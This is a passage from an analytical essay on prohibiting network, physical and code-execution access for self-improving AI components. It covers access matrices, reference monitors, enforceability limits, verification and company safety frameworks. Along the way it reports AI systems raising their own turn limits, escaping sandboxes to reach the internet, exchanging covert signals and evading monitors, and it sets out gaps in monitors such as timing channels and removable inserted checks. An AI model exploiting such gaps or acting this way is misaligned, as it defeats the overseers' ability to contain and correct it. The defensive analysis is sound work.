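| **Release engineer** | Read | Read | Read | – | Replace | Connect |
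| **Safety team** | Read | Read, write | Read | Manage | – | Connect |

The tuner's internet cell is empty. Suppose only the safety team can fill it, and never does. An inspector who checked just this cell would conclude that the company was complying.

However, the build service runs whatever code the tuner submits, and that code has the build service's rights while it runs, so it can connect to the internet. The tuner's cell stays empty because no right has passed to the tuner. Elkaduwe and colleagues call this kind of access *de facto*. In their example, one subject can write to another, which can write to a third, so information from the first can reach the third without any transfer of rights. Their proofs mainly concern direct rights, so even a verified system needs a separate check for indirect access.

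In 1976, Harrison and colleagues modelled indirect access with a command that enters a right in a cell of the access matrix and immediately deletes it. They count this as a leak even though the matrix ends up unchanged, because a real program could copy data in between. Tripunitara and Li prefer definitions that count only rights that remain after the command finishes, which they consider more intuitive. The 1976 definition is safer for a ban on network access because a few seconds online may be enough to do harm.

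The company can repair the system by splitting the build service in two. A *runner* executes the tuner's code and has no connection. A *fetcher* downloads packages on the safety team's schedule and puts them in a store. It never runs the tuner's code or accepts its requests. The runner takes over the build service's rights to the files, tests and logs, and the rest of the matrix becomes:

| | Package store | Runner | Fetcher | Internet |
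|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuner** | Read | Submit code | – | – |
| **Runner** | Read | – | – | – |
| **Fetcher** | Write | – | – | Connect |
| **Safety team** | Read | Manage | Manage | Connect |

The company also needs a test that checks more than one cell. The inspector first excludes the people, whom the company has decided to trust, and marks the tuner. The inspector then marks every program that runs a marked program's code, accepts its requests or acts on files it can write, and repeats this step until no new programs are marked. The system passes if no marked program can connect to the internet. The original system would fail because the inspector would mark the tuner and the build service, and the build service can connect to the internet. The repaired system passes because the inspector marks only the tuner and the runner, and neither can connect.

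Letting the fetcher read its download list from the working files would undo this repair, because the tuner could edit the list and so choose what to fetch. The inspector would then have to mark the fetcher, and the system would fail. The download list therefore belongs with the tests and limits, which the tuner cannot change.

The finished specification might read as follows:

| Part | Rule for the tuner |
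|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The tuner, its successors, and every program that runs their code, accepts their requests or acts on files they can write |
| What they may not reach | The internet, power and cooling controls, and any internal machine or service that the safety team has not listed |
| Which operations it bars | Sending or receiving data outside the list; replacing the live scheduler; changing tests, limits, past log entries or the download list; giving any program more rights than its creator has |
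| Who may change it | Two named members of the safety team, jointly and in writing, before the change takes effect |
| What evidence shows compliance | The current matrix; the inspector's marking test, repeated after every change to the matrix; failed connection attempts from the runner; a record of every right granted |

Once the release engineer has read and installed a new scheduler, the live scheduler's limits replace this rule. Those limits should let the scheduler send job assignments to the data centre's machines but not connect to the internet. Otherwise, only the engineer's reading would prevent the tuner's code from reaching the outside world.

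The example has only a few subjects, but a large company has thousands of services, many with connections that nobody remembers setting up. The marking test works only if the list of connections is complete. It also misses covert channels, because they do not appear in the matrix.

### Binding successors and helpers

A rule that names "version 3 of the tuner" stops applying when version 4 replaces it. The rule has to cover every successor, whatever it is called and whatever machine it runs on.

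Under the simplest form of inheritance, no new program has more rights than its creator. This extends to every new program the limit that Shah and Kathrotia proposed for modified harnesses. seL4 comes close to enforcing this. A program that creates an object has full authority over it and can pass on all or part of that authority, but a properly confined group of programs cannot exceed the authority its supervisor gave it. Elkaduwe and colleagues give the example of an old, error-prone operating system running on top of seL4, where its mistakes affect only its own share of the machine.

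If two components with different limits build a successor together, the successor should have only the rights that both parents have. Suppose one parent can browse the web but not run code, and the other can run code but not browse. A successor that combined their rights could do both, which neither parent can. People can still give the successor more access, but only deliberately, through the procedure for changing the rule.

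A helper agent that the component created is a successor and inherits the component's limits. An agent that already existed, such as an engineer's coding assistant with internet access, is not a successor, and applying the limits to it would disrupt other people's work. The rule should instead bar the component from sending requests to such an agent or writing to files that the agent acts on.

Permissions can also grow without anyone granting them. OpenAI's guide notes that a read-only connection to another service may gain write access after an update. The guide recommends blocking new functions until their owner has reviewed them. If a component has many successors, one such update could widen access for the component and all its successors at once.

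People also need to be able to withdraw access from a whole family of systems. seL4 tracks which authority came from which block of memory, so a supervisor can revoke all the authority a group of programs holds in one operation. Most companies' systems don't track access this neatly. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent may not cancel access credentials already issued to another service, and that cancelling the credentials does not stop work in progress. A rule for successors should therefore require both stopping the agents and cancelling their credentials.

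A computer system can enforce inheritance only on programs created inside it. If someone copies a model's weights to a machine outside that system, the copy is still a successor, but the original access matrix cannot restrict it. The specification therefore also has to bind the people who can copy the weights.

### Banning combinations

Some kinds of access are dangerous mainly in combination. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the danger from autonomous AI comes from several properties together, including ability, autonomy and external access, rather than from greater ability alone. Banning combinations is already common advice for ordinary AI agents. The main concern there is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email.

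Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, since an attacker could then steal the data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a broader version of this warning into a rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

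- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not operate autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. An email assistant would normally have all three, so a developer could restrict it to trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or have a person approve each message.

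In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison welcomed Meta's rule for also covering an agent's ability to change things, because his own version had missed attacks that cause damage without stealing data. Meta's rule permits an agent to read untrusted text and change things as long as it has no access to anything sensitive, but Willison later pointed out that this combination can still cause harm. An exception would spoil the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

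The rule fits self-improving components less well. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change some of a company's production systems. The rule permits this agent if the developer filters everything it reads by author, to keep out untrustworthy material. Such an agent could rewrite the software that trains its successor. Filtering protects the agent from outsiders, but does not prevent harm from the agent's own changes. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and notes that it does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

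Judging each session separately also doesn't work for a system that modifies itself. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet and then access internal systems once it can no longer communicate. A self-improving component could read a malicious page in one session and store its contents in its notes, code or training data, and a later session with no internet access would start from that material. For such a component, property A has to cover everything that has shaped the current version, including what earlier versions read.

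Bans on combinations of access are harder to check than bans on a single kind. An inspector can check a ban on network access by looking for any route to the network, but checking a ban on having both network access and code execution also requires considering groups of agents. If one agent can browse and another can run code, neither violates the ban alone, but they have the forbidden combination between them if they can exchange messages. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from three pairs with three kinds of access to 190 pairs with twenty.

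A ban on combining code execution with network access permits more useful work than a ban on either one outright. A company could have one component that searches the web without running code and another that runs code offline, as long as nothing passes between them without review. The self-improvement loop itself gains little from this flexibility, because it cannot work without running code. For the loop, a combination ban amounts to a ban on network access, and it is simpler to write it that way. Combination bans are more useful for the helper systems around the loop, which may need either kind of access but seldom both.

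### The Forbidden-Boundary Principle

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a general template for writing prohibitions. It starts from the principle that an AI agent must not take actions with external consequences outside boundaries that people have authorised in advance. Ahn illustrates this with the passage in Genesis in which God lets humans eat from every tree in the garden except one. Ahn presents the passage as an analogy and does not ask readers to share the religious belief.

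The garden analogy illustrates nearly the opposite of the principle. In the garden, everything is permitted except one tree, whereas Ahn's agent may act externally only where people have given permission. Saltzer and Schroeder had already justified this kind of refusal by default on practical grounds.

The template Ahn proposes is more useful. It gives each prohibition a record with 15 fields, including the subject, action, resource, required authorisation, approver and route of appeal. Each prohibition must refer to an event that people or software can observe, and the model's assessment of its own conduct does not count. A gate outside the model allows, holds or denies each action. If the gate cannot determine whether an irreversible, high-risk action is permitted, it must not let the action through. One sample record prohibits sending a confidential document to an unapproved address, and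 the gate stops the transfer before anything leaves the network.

Ahn also lists five obligations. The system must never carry out a critical prohibited action that its policy covers, and every external operation within the policy's scope must pass through the same gate. Unauthorised parties must not be able to alter the policy. After a serious violation, the system must reach a safe state within a set time, and people in separate roles must approve a restart. The safe state depends on the setting, since cutting the power to a medical device could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

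Ahn presents these five obligations as requirements and says plainly that the work proved none of them, built no system and ran no experiment. Ahn also acknowledges that "harm" and "human control" are too abstract for software to judge, so developers have to translate the principle into narrower rules and disclose what those rules leave out.

The template also lacks a field for the successors of a self-improving component, though it has one for the subject itself, and none of its five obligations limits who may create new subjects or pass on rights. A company could fill in all 15 fields for the tuner and still have no rule for the next program the tuner writes. It would need to add an inheritance clause and limit the tuner's power to create programs. Otherwise, no general procedure could establish that the prohibition will continue to hold.

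## Enforcing the prohibition by technical means

A specification like the tuner's has no effect until some mechanism blocks the access it forbids. The standard model for such a mechanism is the reference monitor, which checks every attempted access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. On a shared computer, the Air Force had to assume that a legitimate user might be hostile and able to run any program. A developer with a self-improving component is in a similar position, because the component has to run code inside the system.

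The monitor sits between programs and everything they might use, and checks each request against a list of permissions, such as an access matrix. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that no program be able to get around it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without the third requirement, nobody could be sure that the monitor meets the other two.

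A Honeywell computer of the time failed this test. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but programs needed the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have made the monitor far too big, since the operating system and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

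### Tamper resistance when the program rewrites software

Self-modification makes all three requirements harder to meet, especially tamper resistance. A self-improving component's task is to change software, so it may treat a limit written in software as another setting to tune, whereas an ordinary program's task rarely involves changing the mechanism that restrains it. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, Gemini models raised their own turn limit as part of doing the job they had been given.

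The monitor also stays the same while the component improves. Engineers might test the monitor thoroughly against version 3 of the tuner and then rely on it to contain version 30, which may be much better at finding software flaws.

The component may also affect the monitor indirectly, through the tools that engineers use to build it. Anderson warned that anyone building security software must either make sure that the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, contains no backdoor, or check its output independently. AI systems now work on this kind of underlying technology. AlphaEvolve, for example, changed a circuit in Google's AI chip. A developer that lets a self-improving component rewrite the compiler, operating system or processor that the monitor depends on has to check each change as carefully as the monitor itself.

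Developers also increasingly use AI to build their defences. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This may be the only way to keep up with capable attackers, but a model that maintains the monitor could weaken it, accidentally or deliberately. A self-improving component should therefore have no part in writing its own monitor. The safest arrangement is a monitor on separate hardware, built by a separate team with tools that the component has never changed, and kept small so that this is affordable.

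### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, published in 2000, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism knows what the program has done so far. It does not know what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that any rule it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

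1. Each run of the program passes or fails on its own, without comparison with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

The last two conditions can be written in symbols. Let P(σ) mean that the run σ is acceptable, let τσ be the run τ continued by σ, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of σ. Then:

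- if P(τ) is false, P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ;
- if P(σ) is false, P(σ[..i]) is false for some i.

A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation shows at a definite point in a single run. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, in the narrow sense that some particular bad event never happens. Schneider showed that every rule a monitor can enforce is a safety property. However, no monitor can enforce some safety properties.

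"Never opens a connection" meets all three conditions. The violation occurs when a program requests a connection, and the monitor can block that step. The hard part is defining what counts as opening a connection. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and the rule has to cover them all. In the tuner's original set-up, a monitor that watched only the tuner would have missed the connections that the tuner's code could open from the build service.

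The rule "never operates a motor" is enforceable if every command to the motor passes through the monitor. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's result by distinguishing actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor in the motor's control circuit can block a command, while one connected to a camera can only detect that the motor is turning. The monitor also cannot stop people from carrying out a component's instructions by hand.

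Stopping the program may be the wrong response when it controls physical equipment. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may go without some resource for more than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite moment. However, a monitor cannot prevent a violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing. The same is true of a rule that cooling may never stop for more than a minute. To enforce it, an operator needs a second controller that can take over, like the conventional one in Google's data centres.

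"Never influences the outside world" fails the first condition. Suppose the tuner finishes a job at 3:05 instead of 3:00. The processor may have been busy, or the tuner may be using the delay to pass on information. To tell which, an observer would have to compare this run with one in which the tuner held different information. Schneider gives the same reason why no monitor can exactly enforce a rule against information flowing from one place to another. This result is the theoretical counterpart of Lampson's confinement problem.

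A monitor can block some of this influence by enforcing a stricter rule, such as releasing the tuner's results only at fixed times and in a fixed format. Stricter rules also block harmless behaviour, and the strictest forbids the program from running at all.

A monitor also cannot enforce rules about a component's aims. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that monitoring single actions is no longer enough to track the intent behind the work of models that run for hours, days or weeks. A monitor can, however, take earlier steps into account. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows sending and switches at the first read to a state that blocks it permanently. The same method can enforce a ban on a combination of permissions if someone has defined the forbidden sequence beforehand. For a self-improving component,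 the monitor's state has to carry over to each new version, because otherwise version 4 can send what version 3 read.

Engineers can save time by inserting the monitor's checks into the program itself. Schneider and a colleague built prototypes that did this for two types of program, adding code that the original program could not circumvent. The method is risky if a component may rewrite its own code, because the component could remove the checks. A separate tool would have to reinsert them in every new version before it ran, and people would have to trust that tool.

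### Layers of enforcement

Developers combine several mechanisms because any one of them may fail. According to Schneider, monitors that work together enforce all their rules at once, so engineers can build and check each one separately. Combining mechanisms adds protection only if they fail for different reasons, so two firewalls with the same mistaken setting protect no better than one.

| Layer | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
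|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine (a software imitation of a whole computer) | Code inside can use only the imitation computer | The software that separates it from the real machine has no exploitable flaw |
| Separated network | Messages have no route out, whichever program sends them | People know about every link and every shared service |
| Narrow, expiring credentials | A stolen key opens little, and only for a while | The component cannot issue or renew keys |
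| Hardware interlock | Equipment cannot pass a physical limit, whatever the software commands | Engineers foresaw the danger, and nobody bypasses the device |
| Central halt system | A job gets no more output from the model soon after the order to stop | Somebody notices the problem, and every copy of the model is connected to the system |

OpenAI's research environment is the best-documented example. 日本時事新聞 reports that it has three nested boundaries: a sandbox with few permissions runs inside a virtual machine, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Under the August requirements, any job that runs model-written code needs stronger isolation. The requirements also cover software that only processes a model's output, since the output could exploit a flaw in that software.

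When OpenAI's strongest models tested this environment, they exchanged signals between tasks. The outline of OpenAI's October post also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. It is much better for a developer to discover such weaknesses in its own test, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before it resumed frontier training. But Anderson pointed out the limits of such tests in 1972. Other flaws may remain after engineers fix the ones a team of attackers finds, and the system's security is unknown even if the team finds none.

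Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that programs present to get access. OpenAI has been reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in force even when nobody needs them. Expiring credentials are especially useful for controlling self-improving systems, because a successor that inherits a permanent key keeps its parent's access indefinitely. One that inherits an hour-long key soon has to request another, and people or software can refuse. But legitimate jobs also stop when their keys expire, which tempts engineers to make keys last longer.

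Interlocks are the only layer in the table that can work without any software. A mechanical stop on a valve holds even if an attacker controls every computer in the building. However, the system can still do anything within the limit that an interlock sets. To enforce a complete ban on physical control, a developer needs something simpler, such as an isolating switch that disconnects the equipment and that only a person can close.

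### Halting a job and paying for the monitoring

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, introduces a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. When the monitors decide that a job should stop, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if not. This works even if the researcher who wrote the job never included a way to stop it, because the refusal happens where the model runs.

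The 35-second delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh at every request. By Anderson's standard this is a small gap, since a job can continue on an outdated permission for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. Control Room covers every research job that runs a model. If it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from research jobs that use frontier models, and OpenAI is extending this default refusal to its other research jobs. A frontier model therefore cannot escape Control Room by disabling it, but an ordinary fault could also halt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

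Refusing further output does not necessarily stop a program that the model has already started, so a complete halt also requires shutting down the sandbox.

The order to stop can come late. According to 日本時事新聞, when a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job did not stop for 2.5 hours. Control Room and automatic stopping should remove most of that delay, but not the time it takes to detect the problem.

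Detecting problems also takes the most computing. OpenAI says that in its August system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to a series of more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The reported 20% increase in computing applies only to the model use that OpenAI monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its computing this is. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the total. If monitored use accounted for half of the company's computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the whole.

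A reference monitor for network access should add far less overhead, because it acts only when a program tries to open a connection. Schneider notes that checks add little overhead when they happen as the hardware is already interrupting the program, such as during a request to the operating system, but can add a great deal if they happen at every instruction. Most of OpenAI's 20% probably goes to judging whether behaviour looks dangerous, which a ban on access does not require. These detectors and investigators also cannot replace a reference monitor, since nobody can analyse a large neural network completely. They are more useful as an alarm in case the simpler barriers fail.

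OpenAI's isolation ends when employees start using a model for their own work, including work on its successor. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk in its November document, according to 日本時事新聞. At this stage, the company relies on alignment tests, monitoring, filters for dangerous requests and, by default, an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions by its coding agent. These measures make harm less likely, but they do not enforce a prohibition on access, because the model already has it. A red line on self-improving components would have to extend the research-stage isolation to any model helping to build its successor.

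### Proving that the enforcing software works

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a precise specification in every case the proof covers, whereas testing shows only that the program behaved correctly on the inputs tested. A program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. For a reference monitor, the specification might be that no request succeeds without a matching permission.

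Anderson already wanted two such demonstrations in 1972, one that the design is secure and another that the finished system matches it. For decades, this work was too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the small operating-system core, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with a partner called Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the proof impossible.

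These figures measure different things. The seL4 proof covers the full behaviour of the core, whereas the new proofs cover selected security properties. One, for example, shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, provided the programs do one thing at a time and their inputs stay within a set size. A proof that a monitor refuses every forbidden request would have to establish much more. Even so, the fact that one project covered 123 libraries suggests that cost will soon stop being a good excuse for leaving a small monitor unverified.

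Another advantage of AI-written proofs is that people do not have to trust whoever wrote them. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so even a self-improving component could write the proof, as long as it had no control over the checker or the specification. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that it obeys a security rule, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. A developer could require such a proof for every helper program that a component writes. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, but the developer does not need one because it can refuse any program without a valid proof.

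A correct proof can still give false confidence if the specification is wrong. For example, a system proven to meet a specification that omits one way of sending data can still leak data that way. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from a specification, testing it on particular scenarios and comparing the results with what people meant. A self-improving component should not write the specification, because no proof checker can detect that a rule is too weak.

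A proof also depends on its assumptions. Anderson's model assumes that the hardware works, that the system correctly identifies its users, and that somebody protects the building and the communication lines. A proof about a monitor's source code may also assume that the compiler is correct. It does not cover a permission granted by mistake or an unrecorded cable. It also does not establish how the AI model will behave, because that depends on the model's weights, and nobody has a precise specification of good behaviour to check them against. But verification can make it less important to predict the model's behaviour, by showing that one barrier will hold whatever the model does.

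### How an outsider could check

Regulators and competitors have little reason to take a developer's word that its monitor is in place. They could instead rely on audits, signed logs and hardware attestation, which vary considerably in maturity.

Audits are the most mature method. Security auditors already inspect companies' settings and procedures against general standards such as SOC 2, and an older OpenAI proposal, as The Decoder reported, would have added requirements specific to AI. An auditor of the tuner's company could repeat the marking test, try to open connections from the runner, and trace the cables. But an audit describes a system on the day of the visit, and a self-improving component may have changed considerably a month later. The developer also has considerable control over what the auditor sees and may publish, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence.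 Outsiders may learn more after an accident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced their own reports on OpenAI's July breach, according to 日本時事新聞.

Auditors also need a clear claim to check, and a safety case provides one by setting out why a system is safe enough in a stated setting, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a future goal and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. A safety case for a ban on network access could be much simpler than one for a whole model, since it mostly concerns wiring, permissions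 and a small amount of software.

Signed logs let an outsider detect later changes to a record. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, and the system signs the result with a secret key. If the developer regularly gives the latest fingerprint to a regulator, the developer cannot delete or alter an old entry without creating a mismatch. The technique is mature, and web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates. However, it protects only what the system recorded, so a connection that bypassed the monitor does not appear in the log.

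Hardware attestation addresses part of this problem. When a computer starts, a chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The outsider compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. This can show that a machine started with the verified monitor in place, without revealing the developer's other code. It does not show that the monitor works well, so somebody has to inspect the approved version first. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys.

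Attestation is well established for single machines, but much less so for training clusters with many thousands of AI chips. The Decoder describes a proposal to make AI chips cryptographically verifiable and keep a model's weights encrypted until they reach an authorised chip. Encryption would help control copies, which an access matrix cannot restrict once they leave the system. A copied file would be useless on any other machine unless the thief also had the keys or had taken the weights after decryption. The Decoder also describes tamper-evident equipment and remote kill switches, which people were still exploring.

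The three methods work best together. Attestation shows that the monitor was running, the signed log shows what it allowed, and the audit checks the cables and settings that neither can detect. None of them reveals a machine the developer never declared. To verify that no self-improving component anywhere in a company has network access, an outsider would also need a complete list of the company's AI chips, including those it rents, and a way to confirm where they are.

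## What developers and governments have adopted

Developers keep isolated networks, monitors and halt systems in place only as long as a rule requires them to. None of the main rules in force or announced by December 2026 forbids giving self-improving systems physical control, network access or unrestricted code execution. Most set capability thresholds, and the others require developers to assess risks, publish their plans or keep humans in charge in some general sense.

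### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually precise about self-improvement, one of three kinds of ability it tracks that could lead to severe harm. The other two are biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each kind of ability has two thresholds.

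| Threshold for self-improvement | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Apply security controls that meet its High standard |
| Critical | Automate AI research fully. Either of two signs is enough: a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

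The second sign of Critical ability would appear late. OpenAI gives four weeks per model generation as an example of the faster pace, so several months at that pace would produce about three new generations before the halt applied. The first sign, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning, but the framework does not define the term. Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and an online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI should give a criterion for distinguishing such models from a superhuman research scientist.

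OpenAI places only mild requirements on models that reach its High threshold for self-improvement. The required security controls mainly protect a model from theft and tampering. For High ability in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but the self-improvement threshold does not add this requirement. A model could therefore start to speed up OpenAI's research noticeably without the threshold itself limiting what the model may access inside the company.

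The biology threshold in OpenAI's framework is the one that most clearly involves access. A model is Critical in biology if people could connect it to laboratory equipment and it would then complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. This threshold still tests ability, because it depends on what the model could do once connected. The framework treats sandboxes as safeguards, which OpenAI can choose and change, and it does not permanently rule out any particular connection.

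OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence available to them. In the main self-improvement test, models try to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra fixed 32 of them (78.05%), which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. Other tests cover writing fast code for OpenAI's own chips, speeding up the training of a small language model, and data-science competitions.

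The High threshold is defined by a model's effect on researchers, and a debugging score is only indirect evidence of that effect. Comparing what research teams achieve with and without the model would be more direct, though slow and expensive. OpenAI cautions that tuning a small training run does not show that a model can design and operate a frontier one.

In another of the tests, OpenAI measures self-improvement by giving the model a processor, code execution, internet access and five hours to improve a second model. The system card came out seven weeks before the October rule that took OpenAI's frontier training and evaluation off the live web.

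The online critique's main complaint is that nobody outside OpenAI checks the self-improvement threshold. In the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. The self-improvement chapter of Astra's card likewise describes only OpenAI's own tests, while the biology and cybersecurity chapters include outside tests. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. That should help outsiders learn whether OpenAI's barriers work, but evaluating safeguards does not determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

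### What "halt" meant for Astra

OpenAI first faced a Critical threshold on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls after that summer's two-week training pause, and the large run that OpenAI had put on hold restarted on 28 August. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model to customers on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

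The halt was thus partial, and OpenAI decided when to lift it. Simulations based on the Hugging Face incident supported its decision. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. However, according to Astra's system card, the model has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. If a future model reached Critical in self-improvement, the framework would allow development to resume just as quickly, provided OpenAI could specify suitable safeguards in time.

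It was also unclear where OpenAI's Critical threshold lay. After the breach in July, outside experts asked whether the models involved had already reached it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they had not, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold works (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In general, safeguards that start at a measured level of ability will not be in place if the measurement is too low.

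OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Some of its new practices already go beyond the 2025 text. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests and complete an initial period of restricted deployment. This matters more for self-improvement than most of OpenAI's release rules, because a coding agent inside the company is the most likely self-improving component. But OpenAI uses the tests to decide whether employees may use the model, and they do not limit what it can access afterwards.

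### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the first once people have used it to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. The company can confirm that a model has reached the first threshold only after the acceleration has happened.

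Both thresholds call for stronger protection of the model's weights. Google DeepMind also extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of such models, which brings internal research within the framework. The developer chooses the argument for a safety case, which could rest on withholding network access, on monitoring, or on evidence that the model behaves well.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* formerly had two thresholds for AI research, a lower one set at the level of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for the ability to dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems improve. The third version, from February 2026, has a broader threshold for systems that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, including AI research.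 Anthropic's main response is to publish risk reports that describe the dangers and its safeguards. The same version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, so reaching the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause.

Another threshold in the 2026 policy concerns sabotage. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals covertly. Thresholds in these frameworks rarely depend on access, but this one does, so Anthropic could bring a system back below it by withdrawing permissions, without making the model less capable. The policy does not require Anthropic to do so.

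On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a more direct limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research that makes models more able. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment. It restricts use of the newest model, which for two weeks cannot serve as a self-improving component in that research. Because the period is fixed, an inspector could check compliance without measuring the model's ability, using only the date and a record of the model's jobs.

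The 14-day wait gives testers time to find a fault in the new model before it can pass the fault to a successor. Older models can continue the same research during the wait. From the fifteenth day, the new model may also do this research, with whatever network access and privileges Anthropic's engineers choose to give it.

Microsoft has taken positions that are hard to reconcile. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argued in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) for AI that works within limits, and against unbounded, highly autonomous systems. Yet the company has also said it pursues recursive self-improvement, in which people by definition do little or none of the work. Microsoft could do both if people kept the power to approve each version while the system did everything else. Whether their approval counts as a limit depends on how much they understand of what they approve.

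Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has a category for advanced autonomy that includes AI research and development. The company commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and to keeping them paused until it can. This is again a rule about what a model can do, and Microsoft judges when the condition is met.

### Law in the EU, California and China

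Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Governments increasingly use these frameworks in new legislation to hold companies accountable (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), so a company's voluntary commitments can gain legal force.

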